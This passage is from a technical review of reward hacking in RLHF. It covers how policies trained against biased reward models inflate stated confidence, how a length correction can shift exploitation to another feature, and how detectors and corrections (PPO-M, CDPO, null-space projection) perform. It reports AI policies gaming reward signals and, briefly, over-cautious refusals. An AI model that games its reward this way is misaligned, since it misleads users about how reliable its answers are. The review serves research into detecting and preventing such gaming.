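Testing the reward model once on a benchmark may not replace testing it at checkpoints, because a benchmark contains other models' responses and the reward model may behave differently on the policy's. Lamparth and colleagues call the fixed set of prompts and responses the *audit distribution*, and the responses that a trained policy writes the *policy-induced distribution*, which changes throughout training.

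The outcome also depends on how widely the starting policy spreads its confidence, which no test of the reward model alone can reveal.

A reward model's benchmark score does give some information about the policy that training will produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and co-authors (a different group from the one that studied persuasive answers) with ten reward models whose training labels contained different amounts of noise. Under PPO, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Of the four reward models compared in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one with a score of 73.6 produced the strongest. But the policies' average scores differed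 by only 1.2 points, each policy came from a single run, and the KL coefficient varied between them.

### Bias substitution

The problem gets worse when developers correct a bias and then check the correction on a benchmark. A common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on a feature, such as length, and subtracts that part:

$$r'(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - g\,\phi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi(x, y)$ is the feature and $g$ is its coefficient in a linear regression of the reward on several features, fitted to the audit data. Repeating the regression on the same data after the correction always gives a coefficient of exactly zero, so the correction is guaranteed to pass this test. The reward may still depend on length in the policy's own outputs, and the optimiser may start to exploit another feature that raises the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

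They sort the possible outcomes by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| True reward | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which audit data is used, for example human or AI judgements. A shift in either direction counts, so a fall in stated confidence would also go in the right-hand column.

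Their impossibility theorem says that no score computed from the audit data alone can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score may use the true reward of every audited response. The proof is a small example. Describe each response by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data the three are uncorrelated, but in the starting policy's responses length has a correlation of $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality. For normally distributed features with a variance of 1, the correction changes their averages under the ideal policy by

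$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

If length has no correlation with confidence, the correction succeeds when longer responses are worse in the starting policy ($\rho_{LQ} = -0.5$) but lowers quality when they are better ($\rho_{LQ} = 0.5$). The audit data are the same in both cases, and so is every score computed from them. Hedging adds words, so longer responses probably express less confidence ($\rho_{LC} < 0$). If so, the formula predicts that removing the bonus for length raises confidence.

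The theorem depends on audit data that differ from the starting policy's responses. If the developer audits samples from that policy and knows $\beta$, they can estimate the outcome of training without running it by reweighting each sample by $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$. The confidence forecast above uses the same idea. Reweighting becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

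Under the companion sufficiency theorem, it is enough to measure the average true reward and the average of every irrelevant feature on the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction. The proof is short because these averages define the categories. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice, since a developer needs a sound measure of true reward and a complete list of features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a real test can show only "no substitution within the measured panel". Stated confidence is one of the easier features to include because it is a number that a program can read.

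The reporting advice follows from the two theorems. Researchers who claim to have removed a bias should test the corrected reward model in a short PPO or GRPO run, or in best-of-N selection, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They should report how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness changed for at least two starting policies from different model families. They should also report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, because a change of scale acts like a change in $\beta$. If the true reward falls, they should repeat the test with only part of the correction applied. If some partial strength improves the result, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction removes something useful.

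None of the 30 published works in one survey reports enough to establish a successful mitigation. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, twelve show it rising but do not track enough other features, and thirteen leave the outcome undetermined. None measured confidence on the trained policy's outputs. The survey left out work by Leng and colleagues, who measured stated confidence after PPO.

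### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r' = r_\phi - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. Each value had four random seeds, which makes twelve runs. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of user requests. Training lasted 600 steps with $\beta = 0.02$, groups of four responses and a limit of 256 tokens per response. It updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning).

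They then asked each policy 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, requesting an answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They measured sycophancy by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after the user pushed back.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
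| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The changes in confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, ECE and AUROC were all statistically significant at $\lambda = 8$ and borderline at $\lambda = 4$. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which optimisation shifted from length to expressed confidence.

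However, most of the extra overconfidence came from worse answers. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at $\lambda = 8$. Higher confidence accounted for 0.04 of that 0.19 increase, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15. The accuracy result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence scores themselves became less useful, because lower accuracy does not automatically reduce AUROC.

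The experiment shows the change more clearly than its cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on stated confidence in the penalised policies' outputs. They also did not measure whether those policies refused more questions, which would lower accuracy too, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers used to calculate accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

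### What the run without a penalty shows

In the runs at $\lambda = 0$, which are the most relevant to ordinary RLHF, confidence, accuracy and AUROC all stayed close to their starting values. The reward model appears to be the Skywork-Llama-8B that strongly favoured direct answers in Fein and colleagues' tests, so a biased reward model is evidently not enough to inflate stated confidence.

The prompts may be part of the explanation. The set-up doesn't add a request for a confidence score to them, so the policy would rarely write one in training and GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. This fits Leng and colleagues' results on Llama3-8B, where a clear effect appeared only when some training prompts asked for a numerical score.

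The training was also short. If each run used a single GPU, as the paper's description suggests, 600 steps would cover 2,400 responses, about an eighth as many as in Leng and colleagues' PPO runs. Longer training might have produced a shift. Lamparth and colleagues note that Hosking and colleagues had found preliminary signs of more assertive outputs after RLHF, though the models compared had different base models and training data.

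Neither result necessarily holds for PPO, which assigns credit to the confidence digit more precisely than GRPO does. This makes a PPO run with confidence requests a more favourable setting for the exploit. There is little evidence on length penalties under PPO. Miao and co-authors applied the same kind of penalty in PPO runs on three models, and the policy still began to lose comparisons judged by GPT-4 late in training. They attributed the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals, not overconfidence.

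### Corrections that pass their own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. One, by Huang and co-authors, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models and best-of-64 selection from a small Llama model, on 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics questions from GSM8K.

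On the AlpacaEval prompts, the curve-fitting correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. But selection compares responses to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same-prompt correlation went from +0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for long responses became a stronger preference for short ones. The corrected model's selections won 48.2% of comparisons against the original's.

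The same correction significantly improved the selections of two of the five reward models and worsened those of two others. On the mathematics questions, it lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method did better overall and improved four of the five models on AlpacaEval, but it lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's win rate to 46.2%. These effects are modest, and best-of-64 selection is only a rough stand-in for PPO.

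The re-test did not measure confidence, but pooling across questions could hide a confidence bias in the same way. Answers to easy questions may have both higher rewards and higher stated confidence, so a correlation across questions mixes the effect of difficulty with the bonus the reward model gives for the confidence score itself. The metric logged during training should therefore compare rewards for different confidence scores on the same question, as matched pairs do.

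### General detectors

Several groups have built detectors that should work even when no one knows which feature the policy exploits. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short vector. Training favours vectors that predict people's preferences and penalises those that keep other information about the response.

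They then record the vectors of the starting model's responses, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measure how far a new response's vector $s$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

This Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ has a known distribution, so the detector can flag any response whose distance would be exceeded by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is. In tests with four language models, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers, and the other responses were not. *InfoRM* (2024), the earlier version of the work, grouped the policy's outputs into clusters and measured their distance from the starting model's outputs. It found that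 the approach fails with reward models that lack the compression step.

This detector would probably miss inflated confidence. It flags unusual responses, but a response that ends in "Confidence: 10" is ordinary, since the starting policy in the invented log already wrote a 10 one time in five. The exploit makes these ordinary responses too common, which no test of single responses can detect. The compression may not help either, because it discards information that does not predict preferences, and people's preferences depend on confidence.

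*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on video games, simulated robots and simple navigation tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. One detector tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward and raises an alarm when it drops more than 0.5 below its expected value. That threshold would be too lax for stated confidence. In the earlier example with ten capital cities, the correlation between confidence and true reward started at 0.35, so it could fall to zero without raising an alarm.

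Shihab's group also developed evaluator stress tests, which Wang and colleagues' survey describes. During training, the tests change the formatting of the policy's outputs or damage their content, and compare how much each change moves the score. They flag a checkpoint if its gains come from the formatting. This would be the easiest of the general methods to adapt to stated confidence. For the Kazakhstan question, one edit would change the stated confidence from 9 to 2, and another would change "Almaty" to "Astana". If the first edit moves the score more than the second, the reward model rewards confidence more than the right answer.

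The survey also covers adversarial reward auditing, which trains a separate network on the reward model's internal activity to recognise exploited responses, and a method that tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops when the policy starts to ignore the prompt. A policy that always states a confidence of 10 ignores the question at that one token, but averaging over the whole response would probably hide the drop.

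Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from logs of an old one, by weighting each logged action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy often takes actions that are rare in the logs. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests whether this unreliability can be used to detect reward hacking. The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters, a word game with 156 possible guesses and a single random seed. Seven attempts to train a reward hacker with GRPO failed, so the experiment used models trained to imitate a scripted hacker.

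The share of logged data that remained useful after reweighting was 0.00 for every confirmed hacker evaluated this way. It was only 0.03 for the best honest improver, which also triggered the alarm. None of six diagnostics passed the test for being specific to hacking. Another measure, how often a policy chose guesses that the old policy almost never made, did separate the hackers (0.15 to 0.16) from the benign policies (at most 0.05), but the author treats this pattern as tentative.

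Inflated confidence would barely trigger this alarm, because the logs contain every number the policy uses. If only the confidence token changes, as in the invented log, about 26% of the data would still be useful at batch 40. None of these experiments measured stated confidence, so the arguments for or against each detector are based on how it works.

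## Correcting the reward model

If a matched-pair test shows that a reward model prefers high confidence even on wrong answers, a developer can try to repair it before PPO starts. Leng and colleagues retrain the reward model on answers with confidence scores. Fein and colleagues subtract part of the model's internal activity whenever it scores a response, without changing its weights.

### Retraining on confidence scores

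Leng and colleagues call their method PPO-M, short for PPO with calibrated reward modelling. It starts from ordinary preference pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. They add the request for a confidence score to the prompt, which gives $\hat x$, and copy each response twice, once with a random high score $h$ and once with a random low score $l$. Each pair becomes four responses, and the loss is

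$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(\hat x, y_c, h) - r_\phi(\hat x, y_c, l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r_\phi(\hat x, y_r, l) - r_\phi(\hat x, y_r, h)\big)$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses on matched pairs. The loss falls when the matched-pair difference $g$ (high-confidence score minus low-confidence score) rises on the chosen response and drops on the rejected one. If a biased reward model starts with $g = 0.7$ on both, the chosen response contributes 0.40 to the loss and the rejected one 1.10. The gradient is about twice as large on the rejected response, so training mostly reduces the reward model's preference for high confidence on rejected responses.

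The training pairs came from twelve public preference datasets. Leng and colleagues dropped multi-turn conversations and anything longer than 8,192 tokens, then kept about 2,500 pairs from each dataset, or roughly 30,000 in all. Where a dataset included ratings, they kept only pairs whose ratings differed widely. In one mathematics dataset, pairs with similar ratings often contained two solutions that reached the same answer by different routes. On those pairs, the loss would have trained the reward model to prefer low confidence on a correct solution. Four of the datasets had no ratings, so the researchers sampled pairs from them at random.

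The loss never compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so a reward model can't learn from it alone which answer is better. Leng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned reward models that already worked, with one pass over the data for Llama3-8B and two for Mistral-7B. Afterwards, the Llama reward model separated chosen from rejected responses about as well as before, and it now scored the low-confidence copies of rejected responses above the high-confidence copies.

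Adding the ordinary preference loss to the reward model's training as a safeguard seems to have undone the benefit. Llama3-8B trained against the resulting reward model had an average ECE of 0.453 with direct answers, worse than both ordinary PPO (0.411) and PPO-M (0.375). The paper doesn't explain why. Its table for this comparison seems to list another method's scores in place of PPO-M's, so the 0.375 comes from its main results.

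Only the prompts need to change in the PPO stage. As in PPO†, the run with the uncorrected reward model, 25% of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence score. Average ECE on Llama3-8B showed no clear trend as this share rose (0.398 at 50% and 0.364 at 100%), but the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 8.05 at 25% to 7.88 at 50% and 7.74 at 100%.

### What PPO-M did to the policies

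The table gives averages over the six test datasets for prompts that ask for a direct answer, calculated from the paper's results. The last column is again an upper limit on mean stated confidence.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | PPO | 0.541 | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| | PPO† | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.997 |
| | PPO-M | 0.544 | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.919 |
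| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.540 | 0.958 |
| | PPO† | 0.554 | 0.411 | 0.536 | 0.965 |
| | PPO-M | 0.557 | 0.327 | 0.516 | 0.885 |

PPO-M lowered ECE compared with ordinary PPO in all twelve of these comparisons, without reducing average accuracy. The upper limit on confidence also ended below that of the fine-tuned starting models (0.941 and 0.947), so the correction did more than cancel the inflation. But both models are still badly overconfident. Llama3-8B, for example, is right 54% of the time and has an ECE of 0.375.

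The effect on AUROC is much weaker. With direct answers, PPO-M scored below ordinary PPO in six of twelve comparisons, although Leng and colleagues write that it consistently raises AUROC. On Llama3-8B, PPO-M recovered what PPO† had lost and ended about where the fine-tuned model began (0.551). On Mistral-7B, AUROC fell from 0.550 before training to 0.516 after PPO-M. PPO-M was also less accurate than ordinary PPO in some individual results.

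| Setting (PPO → PPO-M) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct, SciQ | 0.911 → 0.898 | 0.068 → 0.027 | 0.651 → 0.612 |
| Llama3-8B, direct, CommonsenseQA | 0.764 → 0.771 | 0.173 → 0.121 | 0.582 → 0.557 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning, TruthfulQA | 0.411 → 0.437 | 0.473 → 0.428 | 0.585 → 0.567 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning, professional knowledge | 0.464 → 0.442 | 0.431 → 0.433 | 0.561 → 0.542 |
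| Mistral-7B, direct, GSM8K | 0.097 → 0.102 | 0.868 → 0.796 | 0.583 → 0.506 |

Other results were better on every measure. On object counting with reasoning, PPO-M raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 0.634 to 0.703, cut ECE from 0.365 to 0.286 and raised AUROC from 0.502 to 0.534. The paper's main example is GSM8K with reasoning, where ECE fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73. The paper presents these as gains over ordinary PPO, but the accuracy figure matches the comparison with PPO†.

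PPO-M probably mostly replaces one default confidence score with another. When Leng and colleagues looked at the probabilities at the confidence position on TruthfulQA, the PPO policy favoured a 10 and the PPO-M policy a 9. Mistral-7B's direct answers fit this explanation well. Its accuracy ranges from 10% on GSM8K to 89% on SciQ, yet the upper limit on its mean confidence stays between 0.85 and 0.91 on all six datasets. A model that wrote 9 after nearly every answer would produce much the same pattern. It would also have an excellent ECE on SciQ, where about nine answers in ten are right, and Mistral-7B's ECE there is 0.011.

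General ability held up reasonably well. Arena-Hard, the second test here, consists of 500 technical problems.

| Version | Llama3-8B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO† | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |

PPO-M scores slightly higher than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench and slightly lower on Arena-Hard for both models. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of 0.05 or 0.1 probably mean little.

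### An ordering, not a probability

The weak effect on AUROC and the new default of 9 are less surprising given that the loss only trains the reward model to rank high confidence above low for chosen answers and the reverse for rejected ones. High confidence means a score from 7 to 10 and low confidence a score from 0 to 3, as in the RewardBench tests. The loss does not determine whether a 7 should get more or less reward than a 10, and the numbers from 4 to 6 never appear.

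The size of $g$ carries some information. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish between answers of a certain kind, and a fraction $p$ of them were chosen in the training data. Its average Bradley–Terry loss on those answers is smallest at $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. An answer that looks 70% likely to have been chosen gets a gap of 0.85 in favour of high confidence, and one that looks 30% likely gets the same gap in favour of low confidence. The sign of $g$ therefore varies between answers, as it would for a fair judge.

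But the policy gets no extra reward for reporting the 70%. Any number from 7 to 10 scores about 0.85 higher than any number from 0 to 3, which at $\beta = 0.01$ is far more than enough to push an ideal policy into the upper range. Within that range, the reference policy and any differences in the reward model's scores determine the choice. The Brier score would favor 7 over 10 here, because at a true probability of 0.7 the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 7 and 0.30 for stating 10.

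The value of $p$ also depends on how the data were built. Half of the responses are rejected by construction, and the loss contains no information about the policy's accuracy, which may be 90% on science questions and 10% on arithmetic.

A more basic problem is that "chosen" means preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Suppose a labeller compares two replies to the Kazakhstan question. One reads "Almaty, the country's largest city and its financial centre", the other just "Astana", and the labeller picks the fuller one. PPO-M turns this pair into two lessons:

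- "Almaty" with a 9 should score above "Almaty" with a 2.
- "Astana" with a 2 should score above "Astana" with a 9.

Filtering by the strength of the preference won't catch a pair labelled the wrong way round if the labeller felt strongly about it. These mistakes may also be most common in assertive text, where they do most harm, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked most of the factual errors in such text.

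The method has the advantage of needing no answer key, so it can use open-ended requests that have none. Its prompt asks the model to rate the "accuracy or helpfulness" of its response, and preference is a fair guide to helpfulness. But some readers will take a confidence score of 9 as the chance that the response is right, and preference is a much poorer guide to that.

### The direct-preference version

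Leng and colleagues adapted the same loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and call the result CDPO, for calibrated DPO. With the implied reward $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_c,h) - r(\hat x,y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_r,l) - r(\hat x,y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

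The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which preserves what the model has already learned. The weight $w$ was 1 for Llama3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-7B.

The confidence terms act directly on the number. Two copies of a response share every token up to the confidence score, so those tokens cancel in the difference:

$$r(\hat x,y,h) - r(\hat x,y,l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid \hat x,y)}{\pi_\theta(l \mid \hat x,y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h \mid \hat x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l \mid \hat x,y)}\right]$$

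CDPO takes low confidence scores, such as 2, from the dataset, so the model trains on them even if it would rarely produce them itself. PPO can reinforce a low score only if the policy writes one.

The relevant baseline is DPO†, which continues ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs without the confidence terms. All the models in this table had already been trained with DPO, and the averages again cover the six datasets.

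| Model and prompt | Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | DPO | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.532 |
| | DPO† | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| | CDPO | 0.496 | 0.329 | 0.579 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning | DPO | 0.606 | 0.348 | 0.577 |
| | DPO† | 0.599 | 0.348 | 0.580 |
| | CDPO | 0.588 | 0.258 | 0.628 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | DPO | 0.557 | 0.395 | 0.553 |
| | DPO† | 0.564 | 0.325 | 0.541 |
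| | CDPO | 0.564 | 0.264 | 0.609 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning | DPO | 0.639 | 0.329 | 0.564 |
| | DPO† | 0.658 | 0.241 | 0.609 |
| | CDPO | 0.653 | 0.184 | 0.657 |

CDPO's gains are larger than PPO-M's and include a higher AUROC, so the confidence scores became more informative as well as lower. In the Mistral experiments, both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and with direct answers CDPO reached an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.516 for PPO-M. Training the model directly on confidence scores may work better than using them to train a reward model and then running PPO against it.

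On Mistral-7B, however, more than half of the fall in ECE came from DPO†, which trained on no confidence scores. On Llama3-8B, the extra data had almost no effect. The confidence terms therefore have a clear effect in both models, but comparing against plain DPO would overstate that effect for Mistral-7B.

CDPO also had some bad results. On SciQ with direct answers, Mistral-7B's ECE rose from 0.015 under DPO† to 0.097, while its AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.724. This means the confidence scores distinguished wrong answers better but matched overall accuracy less closely. On object counting with reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.648 under DPO to 0.567. Leng and colleagues acknowledge some loss of performance and suggest tuning the method further. Mistral-7B's general ability did not suffer. It scored 7.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.83 under both DPO and DPO†, and 15.9 on Arena-Hard,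 compared with 13.4 under DPO and 14.3 under DPO†.

### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues' method requires no retraining. A reward model turns a response into a long vector of activations, and its output layer computes the score from the final layer's vector at the last token, $\mathbf{h}$. They collect this vector for many examples with a given feature ($\mathbf{h}^+$) and many without it ($\mathbf{h}^-$), and take the difference between the two averages:

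$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^- \rVert}$$

For hedging, the two sets contain the same questions and answers, in the hedged wording of their earlier test and in the direct one. Everything except the wording should roughly cancel, so $\mathbf{p}$ points from direct answers towards hedged ones. Before the output layer computes a score, the correction subtracts the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction:

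$$\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the component completely. This is called null-space projection. To remove several directions, the researchers make them perpendicular to each other, then subtract the component along each in turn.

Let $\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-$ be the average difference between the two sets. Because $\mathbf{p}$ points along $\mathbf{d}$, the correction turns $\mathbf{d}$ into $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{d}$. If the output layer is linear, the average score gap is multiplied by the same factor. A gap of 0.7 points becomes 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.5$, zero at $\alpha = 1$ and −0.35 at $\alpha = 1.5$, where the bias is reversed.

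At full strength, the subtraction makes the reward model give the two wordings the same average score, at least on the examples that defined the direction. The difference between their scores still varies from answer to answer. This helps if the original difference combined a fixed bonus for directness with a smaller part that depends on the answer, because the subtraction mainly removes the fixed bonus.

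The hedging results are consistent with this. The table shows how often the reward model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly, as a range over the four question sets. It also shows how many points of accuracy the reward model lost when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer higher, before | After | Accuracy lost by hedging, before | After |
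|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer. When the answer is wrong, a reward model should ideally score the hedged version higher close to 100% of the time. The corrected models' rate is often closer to 50%, as one would expect if the correction makes them neutral on average.

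More encouragingly, the preference for directness now depends on whether the reward model ranks the right answer above a wrong one. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the direct version of a right answer on almost every MMLU question, regardless of that ranking. Afterwards, it favoured directness on 65.4% of the questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it ranked incorrectly. The gap is smaller on mathematics, at 59.9% and 50.8%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B still favoured directness on 60.8% of the mathematics questions it ranked incorrectly.

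Two further checks support the method's use on hedging. A linear classifier separated hedged from direct answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 on the original activations, but only 0.52 to 0.56 after one direction was removed. The correction also carried over to RewardBench2, whose prompts are much more varied than the multiple-choice questions used to find the direction. The corrected reward model changed its preferred response in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the new choices as expressing more uncertainty on average than the old ones (3.29 against 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 10).

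### How strong should the correction be?

Stated confidence was harder to correct than hedging. Fein and colleagues computed a direction for each of the labels "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high", and subtracted these directions at different strengths. They then recalculated the rank correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it had ranked the right answer first.

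| Reward model | Uncorrected | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B more than doubled, to the highest value in the experiment. The same strength cut the correlation by more than half for both Llama-based models, which had started with the highest correlations. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two models' preference for a label already reflected real information about the answer, which the subtraction removed along with the bias. At $\alpha = 1.5$, every model's correlation was close to zero. This may be because, as in the calculation above, over-subtraction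 replaces a blanket preference for high confidence with a blanket preference against it.

So the right strength differs between reward models, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it in advance. A developer would need questions with known answers to tune it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the best setting brought no measurable gain, as the difference between 0.350 and 0.353 is well within the margin of error (0.009). The test attaches the labels only to right answers, so it doesn't show whether a corrected reward model scores a wrong answer higher when it is labeled "confidence: low".

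The correction did little damage to the reward models' general accuracy. The figures are percentages on RewardBench2.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Confidence directions removed | All corrections combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 24.1 | 25.6 |

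The last column shows the results when the directions for length, answer position and hedging are also removed. Statistical tests ruled out a loss of more than five points in every case. That is a generous margin, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

Accuracy on a benchmark depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, but the corrections also changed the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, the hedging correction shrank the average difference between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. In PPO, this has a similar effect to making $\beta$ about four times larger. If a policy trained on the corrected model inflated its confidence less, the weaker optimisation might be part of the reason, so a fair test would require rescaling the rewards first.

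Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the corrected models. The closest they came was best-of-64 selection, which they tried only with the length correction, and that correction made one of the five reward models worse. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem applies here too, so a benchmark score alone cannot establish that a correction will help the trained policy.

### Choosing between the two

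| | Retraining (PPO-M) | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 30,000 preference pairs | 500 to 1,172 examples per question set |
| Known answers | Not needed, because preferences stand in for them | Needed to choose $\alpha$ |
| Cost | One or two passes of fine-tuning on a 7B or 8B reward model | Running the examples through the model once, then a small subtraction for every score |
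| Confidence format | Numbers from 0 to 10 | Hedging phrases and the labels low, medium and high |
| Evidence | Two policies trained with PPO and tested on six datasets, without error bars | Five reward models and more than 27,000 questions, with error bars but no trained policy |

Projection takes less compute than retraining, is easy to reverse, and has been tested more carefully on reward models. But developers need to know what happens to the policy, and only retraining has evidence about that. PPO-M and PPO† use the same prompts, algorithm and starting model, so the lower ECE under PPO-M is good evidence that changing the reward model reduces overconfidence, but weak evidence that the policy becomes better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

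Retraining reproduces the labellers' mistakes, including their preference for confident errors. Projection does not depend on anyone's preferences, but it can only expose a judgement the reward model already makes, so DeBERTa, which could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, gained almost nothing from it. For a reward model that ranks answers well but still rewards confidence in wrong ones, as Skywork-Qwen-8B does, projection is worth trying first because a matched-pair test will show within minutes whether $g$ has turned negative on wrong answers. A short PPO run with confidence requests in the prompts is then needed to check whether the policy learns to state lower confidence when it is wrong.

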